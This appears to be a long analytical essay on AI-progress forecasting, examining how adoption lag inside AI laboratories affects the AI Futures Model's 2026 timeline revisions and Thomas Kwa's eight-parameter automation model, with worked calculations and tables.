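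Narayanan's keynote gives a rough size for one such bottleneck. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and AI isn't reducing the time it takes to decide what to build, or to test, maintain and take responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did all the coding and debugging instantly, the whole job would go at most 1.5 times as fast, however long the company waits.

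Slow adoption outside the laboratory could delay AI progress inside it if developers need feedback from use. Steve Newman, who had raised the objection from Amdahl's law against AI 2027, argues in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that developers can improve an invention only after they see how products based on it perform in practice. The chess program AlphaZero needed three hours of training to surpass every human player, because it could learn entirely by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years, because the developers need field trials to learn what to fix. If AI research is more like Waymo, each generation of AI has to wait until people have widely used the last one.

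If each generation takes 12 months of research and then 12 months of customer use, making research ten times faster shortens the cycle from 24 months to only 13.2 months. A forecaster who accepts Newman's reading should therefore include customers' delay in adopting AI, even in a model of a single AI company.

Newman mentions programming as a possible exception, since developers can improve it in the laboratory. AI research has a further advantage because laboratory staff use agents on their own code every day, and the people who see the failures work alongside those who train the next model. Outside customers need more help. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to companies such as John Deere to fit its models into their work. The feedback loop should therefore be faster for AI research than for most other uses, though a laboratory can learn little from its own staff about how well a model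 works in a hospital.

### Whether the historical cases apply

Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from rebuilding them, retraining workers and changing labour law. A laboratory can move researchers and computing power between teams without any of this. But the example also shows that adding a new technology to an old organisation may achieve little. Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold speedup from a superhuman coder likewise depended on the company redistributing its chips and redesigning its experiments. This is a reason to expect some lag, but the 40 years that factories needed are weak evidence of how long it would last in a laboratory.

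Unlike electric motors, AI may also help organisations adopt it. Newman suggests that proponents of short timelines would reply that AI is flexible enough to adapt to a job, whereas companies had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. They might add that fast adopters could outcompete cautious ones. AI companies face this competitive pressure.

The safety-critical cases are less relevant to most AI research, because a laboratory can discard a failed experiment. Still, Epic's mistake could easily happen in a laboratory. If an agent accidentally trained a model on information from the test set, it would report gains that weren't real, and the staff might not notice until they had used a lot of computing power on the idea.

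Narayanan proposes in his keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks and working automatically. Much experimental coding has low enough stakes for a general-purpose agent to do it automatically, but launching an AI company's main training run does not. Adoption lag inside a laboratory therefore probably varies by task.

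### The remote colleague

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or spoken to anyone on the team. To become as useful as a colleague, AI would need to learn this background, use a computer as a person does, and work on a problem for much longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use effectively equal a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would equal months.

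Once developers had solved these problems, the AI could join a company like a remote employee, reading its documents, messaging colleagues and submitting code. Weaker systems are harder to use because a company has to change its workflows and build special infrastructure for them. Aschenbrenner thinks this work could plausibly take longer than developing the stronger AI. Companies would then still be fitting the weaker systems into their work when the stronger one arrived, and the economic value of AI would jump. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect.

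The argument therefore accepts a long lag for early systems and assumes a short one for later systems. Davidson had also argued that delays may shrink as AI improves, but Aschenbrenner describes an extreme case in which the later system overtakes the earlier one. This happens when

lag of the early system − lag of the later system > time between their arrivals

A system that arrives two years after an earlier one and takes three months to adopt will overtake it only if the earlier system takes more than 27 months to adopt.

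Aschenbrenner was writing here about commercial applications. He accepts that regulation or social choices could slow AI's spread in medicine and law, but argues that automating AI research would be enough to start a feedback loop. Millions of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This step assumes that a laboratory is already making full use of any AI it has that can do its research.

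### How short the later lag could be

Even the comparison with a new employee implies some lag, since Aschenbrenner describes a new hire as useful after a month. An AI can read faster than a person, but it would still lack any knowledge that nobody has written down. Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out in 2025 that when a model learns an unfamiliar task from a user's instructions, it doesn't retain the lesson unless the developer retrains it, so the next user has to give the same help again. Aschenbrenner expected models that can take in very long documents to reduce this problem, and a laboratory could also train a model on its own code and records.

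A laboratory would be taking on thousands of copies at once, which is harder than taking on one colleague because it would have to find work for them, divide computing power between them and decide who checks the results. Some of the tools for this, such as automatic tests, monitoring and permission rules, would probably come from its experience with weaker agents. The short lag for the later system may therefore depend on work done during the long lag for the earlier one. A company that skipped the early systems would still have much of that work to do.

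Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that any agent could replace a worker without careful evaluation and changes to workflows, partly because agents are unreliable. In his keynote, Narayanan reports that across models released by three leading companies over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on a known 70% of tasks, and a company could hand over those tasks immediately. But if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone has to check everything it does. Slow progress on reliability could therefore keep adoption slow even as benchmark scores rise.

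Programmers' experience gives some support to the idea of a threshold. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He attributed the change to better models that could persist through long tasks, and called it extremely disruptive to the usual way of programming. If he is right, better models changed some programmers' work within two months. But this is one expert's impression of individual work, and Narayanan would probably call it early adoption and say that companies have yet to reorganise.

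AI laboratories have found early systems useful without waiting for AI that can work like a remote colleague. OpenAI's research organisation was already giving agents a great deal of work by August 2026, according to Fortune's figure for agent-workdays. A more capable system would therefore add to whatever speedup the laboratory already has, so the jump would be smaller than in Aschenbrenner's account.

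### Where the two camps agree

The AI 2027 team replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team wrote that the main disagreement is over whether recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years, as it expects. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in their September 2025 guide that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

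The joint essay in Asterisk shows that the two sides are closer on adoption than this exchange suggests. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly as they gain confidence in AI and build the infrastructure it needs. They also agree that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology, because it would be better than people at moving to new tasks.

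Both camps thus accept that adoption is slow before the threshold and that this pattern breaks after it. They disagree about when AI will cross the threshold and whether a laboratory can reach it on its own. In late 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect strong AGI soon and think building it would require slow feedback from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

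The agreement is partly a matter of definition, because an AI that adapts as well as the best people will fit into a company more easily.

### What changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have since come to see AI as more capable of working independently. The joint essay had predicted that AI would not be able to work independently for long periods before strong AGI. In a May 2026 critique of Google's account of how its agents built an operating system for $916, they and their colleagues described mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

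Narayanan also said in his keynote that the normal-technology framework applies "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He said self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because developers can measure those gains. Efficiency gains are a large part of software progress in takeoff models. Software inside a laboratory could therefore improve very quickly while the economy adapted slowly. Narayanan still expected the economy to take decades to adapt.

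Another essay from May 2026 notes that someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it. This implies that the lag depends on the user as well as the technology. A small research team that chooses its own tools should also adopt AI faster than a hospital, though a large laboratory may still need approval from several departments.

Between April and late 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved their median dates for strong AGI later by two, four and two years respectively, because of events and improvements to their timelines model. The revisions did not change the claim that adoption would be quick once AI reached the threshold.

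### A fixed lag or a collapsing one

If Narayanan's argument applied to laboratories, a forecast based on it would have a long lag that hardly changes as AI improves. In a forecast based on Aschenbrenner's argument, the lag would shrink sharply once AI can work like a colleague.

As an illustration, suppose an early system arrives in January 2027 and doubles the pace of software progress once the laboratory has fully adopted it. At the pace without AI help, the remote colleague is three years away. If software accounts for half of AI progress, full use of the early system makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. For simplicity, the whole benefit of each system arrives at the end of its lag:

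| Lag for early system | Lag for remote colleague | Early system in full use | Remote colleague arrives | Remote colleague in full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| 2 years | 2 years | January 2029 | September 2029 | September 2031 |
| 2 years | 3 months | January 2029 | September 2029 | December 2029 |
| 4 years | 4 years | January 2031 | January 2030 | January 2034 |
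| 4 years | 3 months | Overtaken | January 2030 | April 2030 |

A fixed lag of four years delays the full speedup by five years, because the laboratory also takes longer to develop the remote colleague. If the lag falls to three months, the delay is only 15 months. The delay would be no longer than that even if the laboratory never adopted the early system, because the remote colleague would still arrive in January 2030. With a fixed lag of 20 years, the full speedup would not come until 2050.

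If the lag collapses, the length of the lag for early systems mainly affects how sudden the speedup is. In the third row, research doubles in speed 11 months before the remote colleague is in full use. In the last row, the laboratory goes from no speedup to the full effect in one step. The date depends more on the lag that remains after the threshold, such as the time needed for safety tests and approvals.

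## The AI Futures Model and its 2026 revisions

AI 2027 used one simulation to forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive and another for the year after that. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, replaced both with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole period up to superintelligence. In August 2026 the project added coding uplift as a starting point for the model, alongside METR's time horizon, and gave uplift the most weight. Unlike a time horizon, which depends only on what an AI can do, coding uplift also depends on how well a company's staff use the AI, so the change affects how the forecasts treat adoption lag.

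### How the model works

The model repeats a cycle:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do.
2. The model combines AI and human work on those tasks into a single quantity of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and the computing power available for experiments determine how fast the company can carry out experiments.
4. *Research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth.
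5. The resulting research makes software more efficient. This raises effective compute, as does the company's growing supply of chips.

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project makes the curve level off above 100%, so that AI can do every coding task once effective compute is high enough. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some of the work.

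In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, multiplying parallel coding labour by 100 helps about as much as making each coder ten times faster. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Research taste then becomes the main source of acceleration.

The model's first milestone is the *automated coder* (AC), which could replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of its computing power. This requirement is weaker than the one for the superhuman coder, which also had to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. The AC is followed by the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must also match the best human researcher's taste, then by *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then by superintelligence.

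The AI Futures Project tests whether research would keep accelerating after full automation if only research taste improved. With median settings, each doubling of the research speedup would take about 20% longer than the last. In Forethought's notation, this is an r of about 0.8, below the threshold of 1 needed for doublings to get faster. Successive doublings do get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027's forecast. In practice, the supply of chips also grows, so takeoff can be fast even when better taste alone would not sustain it.

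The milestones treat adoption differently. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. As with Davidson's "readily", the milestone can therefore arrive before anyone has adopted the system. The definitions of AC and SAR include no preparation period. But the project also describes AC as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company would be unlikely to prefer that until it had learned to work with the AI, so on this description part of the adoption lag comes before the milestone.

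### Why the superhuman coder moved to 2031

With Lifland's median settings, the time-horizon version of the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
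| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two years in the first row have two causes. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it overstated AI's effect on research in the years before the superhuman coder. The interpolation error explains only half of that overstatement. Even the intended formula gave larger early speedups than the new model, in which most of the speedup comes later.

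New data affected the forecast less than these changes to the model did. About 0.6 of the five years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings predicted.

If early AI systems speed up research less, a laboratory loses less time by adopting them late. In the December model, a laboratory that was slow to use its 2027 systems would reach the superhuman coder milestone only slightly later. The same delay would matter much more close to the milestone, when the speedup is rising steeply.

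### From time horizons to coding uplift

The December model still relied on METR's time horizon to decide how much effective compute an AC would need. Kokotajlo disliked relying on it so heavily, because nobody knew whether an AC needed a time horizon of a month or a hundred years. Changing the assumed trend from superexponential to ordinary exponential growth delayed AC in his forecast by five years, to 2034. He wrote at the time that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if there were enough data.

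The next revision showed the same weakness. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update attributes this to two changes. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering the requirement alone brings AC forward by about six months.

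*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. Each forecaster weights the three methods, with the most weight on uplift. The model already predicted coding uplift at each level of effective compute. In the uplift version, the forecasters enter the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates how much effective compute an AC needs.

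### The simple version

The same update includes a simpler calculation with three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months, then

months to AC = d × log₂((uplift at AC − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed (uplift minus 1). The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

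Other inputs give different dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The figure of 32 is the full model's median uplift at AC. The project suspects it is slightly too high, because the model doesn't allow for using AI on tasks that people do more efficiently. Choosing 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. By comparison, the six-week and ten-year time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland once proposed for a superhuman coder are more than six doublings apart.

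The current uplift is much more uncertain. The estimates of an uplift of 4 and a 3.5-month doubling time come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, while 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for the uplift, taken from a METR study. The forecast dates for AC under these two uplift values are more than two and a half years apart.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's update, one reader objected that uplift multiplies human work, so even an enormous uplift produces nothing without humans. By Amdahl's law, an AI that instantly did 95% of the coding would provide an uplift of 20, but the company would still need engineers for the other 5%. The simple version therefore works only if AI learns to do the last few tasks at about the time uplift reaches 20. The full model avoids this assumption by calculating when AI can do all the tasks.

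### A constant lag needs no separate term

Measured uplift is the help that staff actually get, so it already reflects any delay in learning to use new systems. Suppose staff get the full benefit of each system five months after it becomes able to do the work, and the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Staff are then always one doubling behind, so when measured uplift is 2, the company's newest systems could provide an uplift of 3.

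Those systems could provide an uplift of 20 in about 16 months, but staff would get it only five months later. The extrapolation's result of 21 months already includes this adoption lag, so adding another five months would count it twice.

The extrapolation therefore estimates when AI will be in use, while a forecast from time horizons estimates when it will be capable, so with perfect inputs the time-horizon date would be earlier by the length of the lag. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs gave nearly the same date for AC under all three methods, which he took as a reason for slightly more confidence. This agreement doesn't show that the lag is short, because the thresholds are too uncertain to reveal a difference of a few months.

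Revenue reflects a different lag, the time customers take to find uses for AI's abilities. The model assumes that the leading company's revenue rises exponentially with capability. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Some of that growth may come from customers finding uses for abilities that AI already had. The project acknowledges that revenue also depends on other factors and tries to allow for them when choosing its inputs.

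The full model links uplift to capability instead of calendar time, so the lag in the model in effect halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the real lag stays constant, this causes an error when progress speeds up.

The model's own code had a similar problem. It calculated how much effective compute a given gain in time horizon required as if AI were not yet speeding up progress. AI was already speeding it up, so effective compute had been growing faster than the rate used in the code, and each gain had required more of it. The simulation then applied the faster, AI-assisted growth to a requirement that was too low, which made AC arrive too early. The August update corrected this.

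### A shrinking lag makes the extrapolation too fast

If staff are getting quicker at adopting new systems, uplift rises both because AI is improving and because people are catching up with abilities it already had. Extrapolating uplift assumes that all of this growth can continue, but the growth from catching up has to stop when no lag is left.

For example, suppose uplift's extra speed doubled twice in ten months while the adoption lag fell from eight months to three. At the start, staff were getting the benefit of AI from eight months earlier. At the end, they were getting the benefit of AI from three months earlier. In ten months of calendar time they had moved through 15 months of AI progress, so the underlying doubling time was 7.5 months instead of 5. In general:

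underlying doubling time = measured doubling time × (1 + fall in lag/length of measurement)

Applied to Kokotajlo's medians, with the lag staying at its new length from August 2026, the correction gives:

| Fall in lag over the previous ten months | Underlying doubling time | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1 month | 5.5 months | July 2028 |
| 3 months | 6.5 months | December 2028 |
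| 5 months | 7.5 months | April 2029 |

If the lag fell by five months, the forecast would therefore be almost eleven months too early. Further reductions in the lag could offset only a little of this error, because eliminating a remaining lag of three months would bring the date forward by only three months. If the lag is instead getting longer, for instance because a company tests more powerful systems for longer before letting staff use them, measured growth in uplift would understate how fast AI is improving, and the forecast would be too late.

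Kokotajlo's estimate may already offset some of this error. The staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about two months, which the forecasters lengthened to 3.5 months because one of the models in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. By the formula above, lengthening the doubling time from 3.5 to 5 months would roughly offset a three-month fall in the lag over the seven months between the surveys. But the forecasters did not make the adjustment for that reason, and they do not estimate how the lag had changed.

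### Training runs and a minimum length for takeoff

The August update also added training delay. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that a company could use better algorithms almost immediately. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run, so an improvement that needs retraining helps research only after the company has trained a model with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The project originally wanted the feature to study policies that slow AI by limiting the computing power available for development.

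A model still starts helping as soon as it is trained. The update doesn't describe any delay after training for staff to connect the new model to their systems or decide what it may do.

Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for this update, separately allowed for steps that the model may have missed. Real research has many more interacting stages than the simulation, and Halstead noted that until recently the project had forgotten one of them, retraining. He therefore set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a randomly chosen 25% of simulations.

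This minimum differs from an adoption lag because it affects only the fastest takeoffs. It lengthens a two-month takeoff to six months in only a quarter of cases, and it never changes a one-year takeoff. A three-month lag before AC was in full use would lengthen every takeoff, from two months to five or from a year to 15 months. Halstead also capped the length of takeoff, with equal chances of a two-year, five-year or ten-year cap or none, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips.

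### As fast as is technically feasible

In August 2026, the project's forecasters decided that all forecasts from then on would be conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, their documentation had implied that forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none.

With this condition, the forecast no longer includes adoption lag caused by legal waiting periods or by a company's decision to delay a model for safety reasons. The time staff need to learn what a system can do is harder to classify, but no company could reduce it to zero, so a forecast of the fastest feasible progress should include it.

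Readers who expect such pauses have to adjust the published dates themselves. Pauses that recur with every model also slow the research leading to the next one, so they cannot simply be added to the final date.

### The forecasts in 2026

The forecasters adjust the model's results for factors it leaves out, such as a shortage of training data or mistakes in the model itself. Their overall medians for AC moved earlier twice during 2026:

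| Forecaster | Before April | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple calculation gives with his inputs. In the full model, uplift's doubling time shortens as AC approaches and AI speeds up research along the way, though slower growth in computing power and staff works against this.

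Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, a rate at which AC would arrive in mid-2027. But in August the research speedup was further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

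The project's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), moved the dates much earlier on 10 November. Every author now expects a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since a SAR must also meet the requirements for AC, they expect coding to be fully automated by then too. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

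The main reason was a report by METR on progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives an AI-driven speedup of 1.7, the figure used in the November update.

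That figure refers to all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so the research speedup must be larger. It would be 2.4 on Lifland and Jurkovic's older assumption that software accounts for half of progress. The estimate also depends on how METR judged the difficulty of its tests, and 凤凰网 reports that other assumptions gave an acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR:

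| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI-driven speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
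| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The most detailed model gives the earliest date, but that date depends on simulations that were unlikely under the model's August version. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, that version gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. In the simulations behind the date, AI typically has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, give this some support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored level with human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

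### A sudden speedup and a closing lag

Selecting simulations that match a measured speedup is another form of calibration, so it accounts for a constant adoption lag but not a shrinking one. A simulation with no adoption lag can match a sudden rise in the speedup only if its AI has become more capable or its research responds more strongly to AI. In a real company, the speedup could also rise because staff began making full use of systems they got months earlier.

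Lifland and colleagues also ran a version that required an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This moved the SAR later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical simulation that reaches 1.7.

The extra speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the adoption lag fell by three months over the same period, the underlying doubling time was about five months. The research speedup was behind the AI 2027 scenario in August and five months ahead of it in November. A shrinking lag could explain this change, but so could faster AI progress or the switch to METR's estimate as the measure.

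Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation, that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts staff's reports of their own uplift, and argues that a SAR might not lead quickly to TED-AI, which needs data from fields outside AI research.

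Providing the extra computing power may itself be part of adopting AI. Tadepalli points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company should give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did this in 2026, some of the measured acceleration came from a reorganisation that it cannot repeat indefinitely.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

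## Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon study, found the 33-parameter AI Futures Model very complex and too sensitive to guesses about time horizons. One setting, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a simpler eight-parameter version, which METR (2026) published as a research note in February. Its median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research in 2032, though the note gives both the middle and the end of that year.

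Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the parameter values as educated guesses. Because the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, Kwa uses it to forecast the automation of research and not the takeoff that follows.

### The two equations

The first equation gives the speed of software progress, and the second gives the share of research that AI does:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

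f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S′ is the rate at which S increases, and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses to fit time horizons. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of AI software | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
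| f | Automation fraction | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α and ζ | Returns to labour and to computing power | They add up to 0.8 to 1, and α is 12% to 35% of the total |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can automate half of research tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| v | Automation velocity | 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2 |

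When AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks, people move to the rest, so the labour on each remaining task rises from L to L/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law applied to labour. Research speeds up by less than labour increases. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so doubling labour makes research 16% faster.

Progress raises S, which raises effective compute (C × S). In the second equation, higher effective compute raises the automation fraction, which feeds back into the first equation. Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn from the ranges above. In most runs, AI software became 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035, and research output rose 300-fold to 3,000-fold.

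### Cautious and less cautious assumptions

The note, as METR first published it, listed three deliberately conservative assumptions:

- AI never automates all of AI research, however capable it becomes. In the AI Futures Model, it eventually automates all coding.
- Extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another.
- Time horizons don't grow superexponentially. The note assumes instead that software efficiency grows fivefold a year.

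Kwa removed the third from the list a day later. The equations stayed the same, and time horizons do not appear in them.

Other simplifications make the forecast earlier. The first equation multiplies labour by computing power, each raised to an exponent, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. Unlimited labour would then produce unlimited progress even if computing power stayed fixed. The AI Futures Model makes labour and computing power depend on each other slightly more. Kwa replies that the ratio between them changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period, so the choice matters little. An online commenter who tested a version with stronger bottlenecks found that it delayed the forecast by perhaps two years.

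Kwa's model also assumes that AI is never the slowest part of research once it can do a task, whereas in Davidson's model a shortage of chips can hold AI workers back.

### Automation velocity

The parameter v, or *automation velocity*, sets how quickly gains in capability become automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for the automated share of tasks to rise from 50% to 73%. That factor is about 4.5 at the fast end of Kwa's range, 17 in the middle and 67 at the slow end.

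The second equation has a simpler form:

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (C × S/E)^v

The left side is the speedup of labour. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) grows exponentially. The AI Futures Project later made the same assumption about coding uplift in its three-input calculation. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, the extra speed doubles about every nine months. Kokotajlo estimated five months, but for coding alone.

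In a sensitivity analysis, Kwa varied one parameter at a time and drew the others from their ranges. Changing v or β had a large effect on the date of 99% automation. Values of 1/v above 3.6 pushed the median to 2036, and a β of 0.9 pushed it to 2034. The other parameters, including the weight on labour, had modest effects.

The commenter who added bottlenecks also ran the model with no software progress. Growth in computing power alone still led to 99% automation by 2045, so much of the forecast comes from the assumed supply of chips and the shape of the automation curve. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

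### What a lag would do

Automation at any moment depends on effective compute at that moment, so the model has no adoption lag. It has no training delay either, because a software improvement immediately makes the best AI more capable. The note describes f both as the share of tasks that AI could automate and as the share it has automated, which are the same when there is no adoption lag.

One can add a lag by calculating f from the effective compute of some months earlier. The figures in the rest of this discussion of lags come from a separate calculation with the note's equations and ranges, not from Kwa.

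In early 2026, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year in the model (5 × 2.6). With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of its range, a year of growth adds log(13)/2.85 = 0.9 to the log-odds of automation, which is the logarithm of f/(1 − f). A one-year lag takes the same amount away. When the laboratory's best system could automate 50% of tasks, the laboratory would be automating only 29%, and labour would be 1.41 times as productive instead of twice. A faster automation velocity makes a lag more costly, because each month of progress brings more automation:

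| Lag | Fast automation (1/v = 1.5) | Middle (1/v = 2.85) | Slow automation (1/v = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% in use, speedup 2 | 50%, 2 | 50%, 2 |
| 3 months | 39%, 1.65 | 44%, 1.8 | 46%, 1.86 |
| 1 year | 15%, 1.18 | 29%, 1.41 | 35%, 1.54 |

These speedups apply to labour, and with α at 0.21, cutting the labour speedup from 2 to 1.41 slows software progress by only about 7%. The rest of research output depends on computing power, which keeps growing whether or not the laboratory has adopted its latest AI. In a run with every parameter in the middle of its range, research output rises about 600-fold between 2026 and 2035. Computing power contributes a factor of about 110, and human and AI labour together contribute a factor of about 5.

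The same run reaches 99% automation in early 2033, close to the note's median. A one-year lag delays the arrival of a system *able* to automate 99% of research by less than two months. The laboratory then takes another year to put the system to full use, so the lag accounts for nearly all of the delay in reaching 99% automation. Even if the laboratory never automated more than it had in January 2026, the system would arrive only about nine months later than it would without a lag.

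This result depends on the low weight on labour. Kwa's range describes the benefit of having more labour, but making each researcher faster may help more. A later note, Kwa (2026), cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed is proportional to labour speed raised to the power 0.55. With that exponent, a one-year lag at 50% automation would slow progress by about 18% instead of 7%.

### A slow curve and a late one

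A low automation velocity and an adoption lag both reduce the amount of automation in use, but they do so differently. A low v stretches the whole curve, so the shortfall in time keeps growing. A lag moves the curve later by a fixed amount. Suppose AI becomes able to automate half of research in year 0, and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Reaches 99% after |
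|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle v, no lag | 50% | 71% | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5.1 years |
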